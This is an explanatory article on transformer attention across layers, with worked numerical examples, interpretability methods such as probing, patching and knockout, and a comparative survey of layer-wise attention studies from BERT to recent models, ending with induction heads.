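# How transformer attention changes across layers

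## Attention, layers and the tools used to study them

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's output vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from other positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

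Every layer uses the same attention formula, but each learns its own weights during training, and each layer after the first works on vectors that earlier layers have already changed. What attention does can therefore differ considerably between the first layer and the last. Researchers study these differences partly by examining attention maps or the vectors between layers, and partly by disrupting part of the computation and observing how the output changes.

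### The residual stream

Researchers call the vector at each token position the residual stream, because blocks add to it and never overwrite it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original token vector, called the embedding, plus everything earlier blocks have written. What a block writes stays there unless a later block writes its negative. The stream has hundreds of entries per position in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different blocks can use different parts of it without disturbing each other.

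In current models a block works in a fixed order: normalise, compute, add. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the rule for the Llama family of models as

$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\text{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

Here $H_i$ is the residual stream before block $i$, with one row per token position, and $F_i$ is the block's attention or feed-forward computation. RMSNorm rescales each row to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the row. The block therefore receives only the row's direction, but its output is added to the original, unnormalised row. This arrangement is called pre-norm. Early transformers instead normalised after each block (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). With pre-norm, an addition of fixed size changes the next block's input less when the row is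 already long.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at each position once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### One attention head on three tokens

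An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own result to the stream. A head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. From the normalised vector $x_i$ at each position it computes a query $q_i = x_iW_Q$, a key $k_i = x_iW_K$ and a value $v_i = x_iW_V$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$:

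$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_{j \le i}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,v_j\Big)W_O$$

$A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The weights in each row are nonnegative and sum to 1. The limit $j \le i$ makes the head causal, which means that a position receives nothing from later positions. Those positions would otherwise reveal the token that the model has to predict. In practice, a mask enforces this limit by setting the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

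Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores from becoming too large. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that if the entries of $q$ and $k$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_{\text{head}}$, so without the division, long vectors would produce large scores and put nearly all the weight on one position. Apart from the mask, the formula doesn't account for word order, so models have to supply that information separately. Llama does this by rotating the queries and keys according to their positions.

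This example uses the text "the red car", a residual stream with two entries per position, and a head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers, so $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}} = 1$. The weights are $W_Q = (0, 1)$, $W_K = (0.5, -0.5)$ and $W_V = (2, -1)$. For example, the query is 0 times the first normalised entry plus 1 times the second.

| Token | Residual stream | After RMSNorm | Query | Key | Value |
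|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red | (3, −3) | (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| car | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

At "car" the query is 1, so the scores for the three positions are 0, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.245 for "the", 0.665 for "red" and 0.090 for "car". The weighted sum of the values is 0.245 × 1 + 0.665 × 3 + 0.090 × (−3) = 1.97. If $W_O = (0, 1)$, the head adds this number to the second entry of the stream at "car", changing the vector from (−1, 1) to (−1, 2.97). The same steps at "red" give weights of 0.731 for "the" and 0.269 for "red". At "the" there is only one position to attend to, so it gets a weight of 1.

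### Where to look and what to copy

The four matrices act in pairs. The scores depend only on the product $W_QW_K^{\top}$, the query-key part of the head, which determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value part, $W_VW_O$, alone determines what the head copies from a position and how it writes that into the stream. Elhage and colleagues recommend analysing the two parts separately, and the small example shows why that works. Doubling $W_V$ doubles what the head writes at "car", from 1.97 to 3.94, without changing any of the weights. Reversing the sign of $W_Q$ swaps two of the weights, so that "car" now gives 0.665 to itself and 0.090 to "red", but the values stay the same.

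The separation holds within a single head. But in a deeper layer, both parts read a residual stream that earlier heads have written to, so an earlier head can change both which positions a later head attends to and what information it reads from them.

A larger weight does not always mean a larger contribution. In the example, "the" has a weight of 0.245 and adds 0.245 to the sum, while "car" has a weight of only 0.090 but subtracts 0.270 because its value is larger in magnitude. Ferrando and colleagues note that attention maps in general have this limitation, because the weights do not reflect the size of the vectors they multiply.

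Only attention moves information from one position to another. Normalisation, the feed-forward block and the unembedding all process each position separately. A model with no attention could predict the next token only from the current one, which amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which. So if a model correctly completes "The Colosseum is in", any information about "Colosseum" at the last position got there through attention. It may have taken several steps. For example, information can move from one position to a second in layer 5, then from the second to a third in layer 9. This movement between positions is called routing.

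### Summarising an attention map

A single attention head produces one weight for each pair of positions, and a model can have hundreds of heads. Comparing layers therefore requires summarizing each attention map as a number.

The row entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} \log A_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is 0 when all the weight goes to one position, and $\log i$ when position $i$ spreads its weight evenly over every position it can attend to. For "car" the entropy is 0.83 with natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.10. Because the maximum rises with $i$, entropies from texts of different lengths are hard to compare without correcting for length.

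Mean attention distance, $\sum_j A_{ij}(i-j)$, is how far back a token attends on average. For "car" this is 0.245 × 2 + 0.665 × 1 = 1.16 positions. The average can mislead. A head at position 101 that gives half its weight to the first token and half to the previous token has a mean distance of 50.5, but gives no weight to tokens around 50 positions back.

The simplest summary is the share of weight on a given position, such as the previous token or the first one. For example, "car" gives 0.245 of its weight to the first token, "the". This measure can also mislead, because the first token can only attend to itself and other early tokens have few positions to attend to. The average share on "the" is 0.66 over all three rows, but 0.49 without the first row.

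The first token also needs care because in many models it is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the weight regardless of its meaning. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) drops the special token that opens the text and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. Dropping "the" from the example in the same way would raise the weight from "car" to "red" from 0.665 to 0.88. Two studies can therefore report different numbers for the same head if only one of them makes this adjustment.

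### Reading the vectors between layers

Three common tools read the residual stream without changing the computation.

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors at a given layer to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe does well on new sentences, a weighted sum of the vector's components can pick out the property at that layer. This does not show that the model uses the property, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The probe may also have learned the property during training instead of reading it from the vectors. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task in which the probe has to learn randomised labels. The probe's accuracy on the real task counts as evidence only if it is well above its accuracy on the control.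 A probe's failure is only weak evidence that the property is absent, because the property may be present in a form that no linear classifier can read. Researchers also have to choose the property in advance, so a probe cannot find one that nobody has thought of.

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the vector $h$ from a middle layer, computing $\text{logits} = \text{Norm}(h)W_U$, which ranks the tokens the model would predict next if no further layers followed. It cannot show that later layers use that information, and it can miss information that the middle layer stores in a different format from the last layer. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this problem with the language model BLOOM, where the top token is often just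 the input token in more than half of the earlier layers. The tuned lens, a later variant, tries to correct for the difference in format by training a translation for each layer.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder turns $h$ into a long list of coefficients $z$, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as $\hat{h} = b + Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary's directions and $b$ is a constant vector. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give the usual training objective:

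$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\big]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using too many directions at once. Researchers then label a direction by looking at which texts activate it. An SAE can reveal properties that nobody thought to probe for, but it cannot show that its dictionary is the one the model computes with, since different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well. Even when a direction's coefficient is zero, another direction may carry the same information. Probes and SAEs both rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models store properties as directions.

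In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 papers about model internals and judged that roughly half suggest a stronger conclusion than their methods support.

### Changing the computation

To find out whether the output depends on some part of the model, researchers change that part and run the model again.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many texts. A large drop in performance shows that the model's output depends on the component under that particular replacement, but it does not show whether the drop came from the lost information or from the disruption caused by an unfamiliar vector. Even an average can be unfamiliar. If a component's outputs all lie on a circle, their mean is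 at the centre, where no real output falls. A small drop is weak evidence that the component is unimportant, since some models have backup heads that take over when the usual head is ablated.

Activation patching is more targeted. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces one vector with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, the replaced vector carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Patching doesn't change what the two prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the question is about a place.

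The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Copying a vector from a run that gives the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is enough to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the good one tests whether the right answer depends on it. If a component C works only when both A and B are intact, restoring A alone in the corrupted run does nothing, but damaging A alone in the good run breaks the result. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is enough, and damaging A alone has no effect because B is still intact.

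Patching can establish that a vector makes a difference between these prompts, but not that it is the only route to the answer or that the result holds for other prompts. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add a limit that applies to any study of several layers at once. Suppose head A feeds head B, their outputs are the numbers $a$ and $b$, and normally $b = ma + c$. Suppose also that the answer depends partly on the product $(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$, where $a_0$ is A's ordinary output. If we patch A alone, $b$ still equals $ma + c$, so the second factor is zero. If we patch B alone, $a$ stays at $a_0$, so the first factor is zero. Neither experiment can detect the interaction, but patching both heads at once can.

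Attention knockout blocks connections between positions without editing the vectors themselves. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) stop one position from attending to another by setting the corresponding mask entry to minus infinity in every head of a layer. They do this across a window of neighbouring layers, nine in the 48-layer version of GPT-2 and five in the 28-layer GPT-J, and measure how much the probability of the right answer falls. A drop shows that the prediction depends on the direct connection between those positions in those layers, but not what information the connection carried. If there is no drop, the information may still have passed through a third position or arrived before the window began.

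Knockout also increases the attention weight on the remaining positions. In the three-token example, when "car" is blocked from attending to "red", the softmax raises the weight on "the" from 0.245 to 0.731 and the weight on "car" from 0.090 to 0.269. The head's result falls from 1.97 to −0.08. Part of any measured effect can come from this extra weight.

### Counting depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them usually use relative depth. This is commonly defined as a layer's number divided by the total, so layer 8 of 32 and layer 12 of 48 both have a relative depth of 0.25. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, instead numbers the layers from 0 and divides by the total minus one, so that the first layer has depth 0 and the last has depth 1. The second layer of a 12-layer model then has a relative depth of 0.09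 instead of 0.17. According to the same paper, two layers at the same relative depth may be doing different computations.

The meaning of "block" varies between papers. Sun and colleagues count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, has 64 blocks. Odd-numbered blocks are attention and even-numbered blocks are feed-forward. Their block 4 is therefore the feed-forward half of layer 2, at a relative depth of 0.06. A reader who mistook it for layer 4 would place it twice as deep. Elhage and colleagues call the whole layer a "residual block" and its two parts an "attention layer" and an "MLP layer" (MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, is another name for the feed-forward part).

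"Early", "middle" and "late" have no agreed boundaries. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) defines the middle as relative depths from 0.35 to 0.70. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) counts every layer except the first and last as middle, which in a 32-layer model means layers 2 to 31. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) calls a result at layer 9 of 16 an early-layer effect because that was the shallowest depth it tested. That layer is past the halfway point and well within the *Atlas*'s middle range. Each study therefore has to define its own boundaries, and a claim about "middle layers" is vague without layer numbers and the model's size.

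## Where heads look at each depth, from BERT to recent models

Two 2019 papers mapped attention layer by layer, one in BERT and the other in GPT-2 small. BERT, a Google model from 2018, reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in hidden words. GPT-2 small predicts the next token, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Both models have 12 layers with 12 heads each.

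### The 2019 surveys

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens and averaged each of its 144 heads' attention weights over them. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, gave more than half their weight to the previous token. Five others, four of them in the first three layers, gave more than half to the next token. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the separator tokens, which mark the end of each of the two passages in BERT's input. Evenly spread attention would give the separators about 1/64.

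Individual heads in the middle of the model also tracked grammar. One head in layer 8 linked determiners such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the best rule that always picks a word at a fixed distance. Another linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best such rule. For every grammatical relation that Clark and colleagues list, the best head was in layers 4 to 9.

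Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, measured mean attention distance in GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. Distance was greatest in the deepest layers, although it varied widely between heads in the same layer. The five heads that gave the largest share of their attention to determiners were all in the first four layers, and the top five for proper nouns were all in the last three. Attention matched grammatical relations best in the middle layers.

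In the textbook summary of these findings, which *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* still gives in 2026, early layers attend locally or by position, middle layers pick up syntax and longer-range links, and late layers often spread their attention over many positions.

The surveys support only parts of this. A head can look far without looking broadly, for example by putting all its weight on one token 20 positions back. In BERT, the broadest heads were in the lowest layers, where some gave no single word more than about 10% of their weight. The main sign of breadth in late layers was attention from the marker that opens the input. In the last layer, this attention had an entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. Clark and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training, which uses the marker's final vector to judge whether the second passage follows the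 first, a task that isn't part of GPT-2's training.

Vig and Belinkov's mean distances for GPT-2 exclude attention to the first token, which took 57% of the total and over 97% in some heads. In those heads, the mean distance describes less than 3% of the attention. The initial layers gave the first token little weight, so the trend across layers is based on nearly all the attention in those layers but a much smaller share in later ones.

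### Averages in larger models

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found no clear trend with depth in attention to neighbouring tokens in a 32-layer Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, although this attention should fall with depth if early layers are generally more local. They reported the result in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors. On average, a token gave about 5.5% of its attention to itself and 4% to the previous token. A few heads in many layers gave more than 20%, so heads that focus on neighbours were not confined to the early layers.

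This evidence is thin because the model had a backdoor and the test used one short question, with and without the trigger word. The layer averages differed by up to 4 or 5 percentage points, about as much as the averages themselves. The formula also includes the first token, whose weight on itself is always 1. In a 20-word text, about the length of these exchanges, that adds 5 percentage points to the self-attention average in every layer. This constant can't hide a trend, but it makes the 5.5% figure hard to interpret.

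*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports a much larger count, covering all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, another 32-layer model, on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin set aside attention sinks, which took 60% of the raw attention, and classified the rest using twelve operations. These were defined by where the attended token was, such as one position back or at an earlier occurrence of the current word. Attention to punctuation and words like "the" more than 64 tokens back fitted none of the twelve. The table combines some of the smaller categories.

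| Attended token | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
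| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

These shares hardly changed with depth. The first five rows together received 48–57% of attention in every group of layers, and distant content words received 18–19%.

Most heads also combined several operations. For the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of its non-sink attention. Oskin classed 1,005 heads as diffuse, 18 as mixed and one as nearly pure. These counts depend on how finely the operations are divided. When he merged the twelve operations into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure local heads. A head correctly labelled "local" can therefore still mix attention at several distances.

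The count covers one model processing fiction, and a share of attention does not measure its usefulness. Oskin tested usefulness by turning the attention of selected heads into simple copying rules, such as "predict whatever followed the current word at the place this head attends to". He added each rule to a basic word-based forecaster and checked how often the result matched Mistral's top prediction. Rules built from attention to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9–16 back raised the match rate by at most 0.08 percentage points. Those heads may still do necessary work that a copying rule would not detect, such as marking which words belong together.

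### Retrieval heads

Attention to distant content did better in the same test. Oskin selected 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word. Copying what followed those occurrences added about 1.6 points, compared with at most 0.96 for rules that chose an occurrence from the text alone. He selected heads separately on each half of the novels, and 13 were chosen both times. All 13 were in layers 15 to 22, counting from 0, at relative depths of about 0.50 to 0.72. Average attention to distant content stayed flat with depth, but the heads whose distant attention best predicted the next word were concentrated just past the middle of the model.

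Heads that fetch specific content from far back in a text are known as retrieval heads. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, located them in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters, one for coding and one for reasoning. They placed the same passage at the beginning and end of a long document, then measured how much attention each head sent from the later copy to the earlier one:

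$$R_h = \frac{1}{|N_{\text{post}}|}\sum_{t\in N_{\text{post}}}\sum_{j\in N_{\text{pre}}} A_h(t,j)$$

Here $N_{\text{pre}}$ and $N_{\text{post}}$ are the positions of the two copies, and $A_h(t,j)$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $j$ in head $h$. A score of 1 means all the attention from the later copy goes to the earlier one. Most heads scored low, and almost all the high-scoring heads were in the second half of each model.

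To test whether the other heads needed distant text, Zhou and colleagues limited about 85% of the heads to the most recent 8,192 tokens plus the first four. They also made the retrieval heads more selective during generation and briefly retrained the coding model to match its original predictions. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, the modified model averaged 85.5 on 64,000-token inputs, compared with 86.2 for the original. This suggests that a small group of heads with access to distant text can be enough after retraining. The other heads may still have used distant text before, because the retraining may have shifted some functions between heads.

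A retrieval head late in the model can still focus on very few tokens. On a 64,000-token input, Zhou and colleagues counted how many tokens each of three example heads needed to cover 90% of its attention. A head in layer 2 needed 10,468 and one in layer 24 needed 24,621, but one in layer 43 needed only 21. The layer 2 head is also outside the layers where retrieval heads usually occur.

Zhou and colleagues report that retrieval scores stay highly consistent between documents, so a single long text is enough to find the retrieval heads. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found instead that the active heads change from one generated token to the next. They hid a short fact in a long document and asked the model to repeat it. At each step, they counted a head as active if its most-attended token was in the hidden fact and matched the token the model generated.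 In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active per step, but 238 were active at least once. The sets of active heads at consecutive steps had a Jaccard similarity (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.28, which for two sets of 13 means about 6 heads in common.

These results are compatible because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues average over a whole passage, so a head can have the same score in every document and still be active on different words. Lin and colleagues' method also has a sharp cutoff. If a head's top two weights are 0.31 and 0.30, a tiny change can switch it from active to inactive.

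Lin and colleagues then disabled the heads active at each step and had the model generate that token again. This damaged retrieval far more than disabling a similar number of heads from a fixed overall ranking. The comparison favours the heads picked at each step, because Lin and colleagues chose them after seeing which ones pointed to the token the model was about to produce. Still, it shows that a fixed list of the top 20 heads misses much of what the model uses at a particular step.

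### Which positions still matter

Another approach is to ask how much the vector at each position affects the final prediction. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, did this for GPT-2, GPT-Neo-2.7B, Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B. They used a measure called layer conductance:

$$C_\ell(s)=\sum_d\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}\,\frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

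In this formula, $h_{\ell,s,d}$ is entry $d$ of the vector at position $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $f$ is the logit of the next token. The variable $\alpha$ gradually moves the input from all-zero embeddings to the real ones. The first factor measures how strongly the logit responds to that entry, and the second measures how much the entry changes as $\alpha$ changes. Rahimi and colleagues rescaled the scores to sum to 1 across positions, then slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word appeared once at every position in the window.

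In early layers, the last two words of the window had about 30–40% of the importance, compared with 20% if all positions mattered equally. This share grew with depth in all four models until the last word had almost all the importance. The share of the first two words was highest in early layers, at more than 25% in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo.

This is compatible with the GPT-2 survey, where deeper layers looked further back, because conductance doesn't measure where heads look. No attention follows the last layer, so the last position necessarily has all the importance there. The gradual rise in its importance before the last layer is more informative, and suggests that later layers have less and less to fetch from other positions, even if their heads still point far back.

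When Rahimi and colleagues scrambled the words, the profiles hardly changed, with correlations above 0.99. They conclude that the pattern comes from the model and not from the text. That is reasonable for the average profile, but content may still affect individual predictions, because averaging over all the words hides cases where one particular word mattered. Also, when most of the importance is on one of ten positions, two profiles with the same peak will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere.

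Over most of the depth range, function words on average had more of their importance near the end of the window than content words, which had relatively more at the start.

### Attention weight and contribution

In the "the red car" example, "car" had a smaller weight than "the" but contributed more, because its value was larger. In general, a position's contribution to the head's output is

$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\,v_jW_O, \qquad \|c_{ij}\|=A_{ij}\,\|v_jW_O\|$$

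A large attention weight on a vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output. Kobayashi and colleagues made this point in 2020 in *Attention Is Not Only a Weight* and proposed analysing the length of the weighted vectors instead of the weights alone.

For example, suppose a head at "barks" attends to two tokens, a comma 40 positions back and "dog" one position back.

| Token | Weight | Vector after $W_O$ | Its length | Contribution | Contribution's length |
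|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma | 0.8 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | (0.048, 0.064) | 0.08 |
| dog | 0.2 | (1.2, −1.6) | 2.0 | (0.24, −0.32) | 0.40 |

The comma has four times the attention weight of "dog", but "dog" contributes five times as much to the output. The choice of measure also changes the head's apparent attention distance. Averaged using the weights, the distance is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1 = 32.2 tokens. Averaged using the lengths of the contributions, it is (0.08 × 40 + 0.40 × 1) / 0.48 = 7.5 tokens. Someone surveying heads by their weights would classify this one as long-distance, although most of its output comes from the adjacent word.

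BERT shows a similar gap between weight and effect. Clark and colleagues calculated how much the model's training loss would respond to small changes in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the estimated effect of changing that attention was very small. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when their usual function doesn't apply. The calculation only covers small changes, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model could not attend to the separator at all.

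The length of a contribution doesn't fully measure its importance either, because two long contributions can cancel each other and later layers may not use the direction in which a head writes.

In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) also looked beyond the attention weights, taking the dot product of every pair of output vectors that each BERT head produced at 128 positions. In layer 1, the most similar pairs were at almost random distances. In the middle layers they were nearly all close together, and in the last layer they were slightly further apart, mostly within the same sentence. This is almost the reverse of the idea that early layers are local, but two similar outputs do not show that information moved between their positions, because both could have copied from the same third token.

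### Why the surveys disagree

| Study | Model | Text | Measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | BERT | Up to 128 tokens | Weight and entropy | Neighbour-focused heads mostly early, but so are the broadest heads |
| Vig and Belinkov | GPT-2 small | Sentences averaging 28 tokens | Mean distance, without the first token | Distance is greatest in the deepest layers |
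| Reese and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | One short exchange | Weight on the same and previous token | No clear trend |
| Oskin | Mistral-7B | 2,048 tokens | Share of non-sink weight by operation | Almost none |
| Rahimi and colleagues | Four models | 10 words | Effect of each position on the prediction | Importance moves to the last word |
| Halevi and colleagues | BERT | 128 tokens | Similarity of head outputs | Spread out, then short-range, then within sentences |

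Text length explains some of the disagreement. In a 28-token sentence, no head can attend more than 27 tokens back. Oskin counts anything up to 64 tokens back as local, so nearly all the long-distance attention in the GPT-2 survey would count as local by his definition. Both results could be true of the same model.

How a study handles the first token also affects the share of attention it measures for neighbours. Vig and Belinkov removed the first token, Oskin removed a broader set of sinks, and Reese and colleagues' formula keeps every token. If the first token's share varies between layers, the raw neighbour share varies too, even when the head divides the remaining attention in the same way. For example, if a head gives neighbours half of its remaining attention, their raw share is 40% when the first token takes 20%, and 10% when it takes 80%.

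Averages can also hide specialised heads. Only 13 of the 256 heads in layers 15 to 22 of Mistral-7B consistently attend to distant tokens, so those 13 could change their behaviour completely with little effect on the average for these layers.

BERT differs from the other models in a more basic way, because its heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Five of the nine BERT heads that focused on a neighbouring token attended to the next one, which a causal model's mask prevents. There is little reason to expect BERT's layers to follow the same sequence as those of GPT-2 or Mistral.

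Different tests on Mistral-7B and two closely related Qwen3 models suggest that the heads doing most of the useful long-distance retrieval tend to lie from about the middle layer onwards. Taken together, the newer measurements don't support the general rule that early layers attend locally and late layers attend broadly.

### Attention distance in vision models

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and treat them much like tokens. In *Shallow to Deep*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that average attention distance followed a U-shaped curve across the layers of a vision-language model's image encoder. It was high in the first layers, fell in the middle as attention settled on individual objects, and rose again as attention converged on a few hub patches. Researchers had generally assumed that shallow layers attend to nearby patches and deeper layers to more distant ones.

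Zhang and colleagues describe the earliest attention as chaotic, with patches attending to distant and apparently irrelevant parts of the image. They suggest that the older view came from slightly deeper layers, where attention is local. In a test on LLaVA-1.5, they discarded patches that received little attention, reducing 576 patches to 128. The model kept 93.3% of its original performance when they pruned at all depths, and 94.1% when they didn't prune in the shallow layers. The difference is small, but skipping the shallow layers did better at all three pruning levels they tried, which fits their view that early attention weights are a poor guide to which patches matter.

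## Induction, a computation that needs two attention layers

The surveys describe heads one at a time, but heads in different layers can also work together. Induction is the best-studied example. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, the model predicts B. This lets a model repeat a name or phrase that has appeared only once in the text, even if it never appeared in the training data.

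### How two heads complete "A B … A"

Take the text "Aunt Sally laughed Aunt", with each word as one token. Two heads in different layers can complete it with "Sally":

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends one position back and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The vector at "Sally" then holds both its own token and a mark for "preceded by Aunt", in different directions.
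2. In a later layer, an induction head at the last "Aunt" computes its query from the current token and its keys from the marks. The query matches the key at "Sally".
3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position, which raises the logit for "Sally".

Suppose a match gives a score of 5 and anything else gives 0.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Score from the last "Aunt" | Attention weight |
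|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aunt | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | laughed | Sally | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | Aunt | laughed | 0 | 0.007 |

Without the previous-token head, there are no marks, so every score is 0 and each position gets a weight of 0.25. Matching on the current token instead wouldn't help, because the last "Aunt" would attend to the first "Aunt" and to itself, and the induction head would copy "Aunt".

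The same thing can be written with the matrices. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, let $M = W_VW_O$ be the output-value part of the previous-token head, and let $W_{QK} = W_QW_K^\top$ be the query-key part of the induction head. Ignoring normalisation and all other heads, the stream at position $j$ is $e_j + e_{j-1}M$ by the time the induction head reads it. The score from position $i$ to position $j$, before scaling, is

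$$s_{ij} = (e_i + e_{i-1}M)\,W_{QK}\,(e_j + e_{j-1}M)^\top$$

This expands into four terms. Induction relies on the term $e_i\,W_{QK}M^\top e_{j-1}^\top$, which compares the token at $i$ with the token *before* $j$ and must be large when the two are the same.

### Composition, and where the idea came from

Elhage and colleagues call this key composition, because the earlier head changes the later head's keys. In query composition, the earlier head changes the later head's queries. In value composition, it changes what the later head copies. The two heads then behave like a single "virtual" head whose attention pattern is the product of their patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in a row move information two positions. Key and query composition don't reduce to a single head like this, because they change where the later head attends.

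"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) introduced the term "induction head". It compares small models with attention blocks but no feed-forward blocks. In the one-layer model examined, 10 of the 12 heads already copied tokens, but only through fixed associations between three tokens: one earlier in the text, the current one and the next. These associations also interfere with each other. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

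Induction heads appeared only in models with at least two layers. To check that they weren't relying on ordinary word statistics, Elhage and colleagues gave a two-layer model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The heads still attended to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token. The weights also supported this account. The induction heads' matrices that should match a token with itself and copy it to the output had mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix would have about as many negative as positive ones. Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own scores.

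*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 follow-up by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, linked the appearance of these heads to the model suddenly getting better at using earlier text during training. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, saw similar timing in a 124-million-parameter model built like GPT-2. Between steps 800 and 1,000 of 17,600, the model's five leading induction heads all came to depend strongly on the content of the text.

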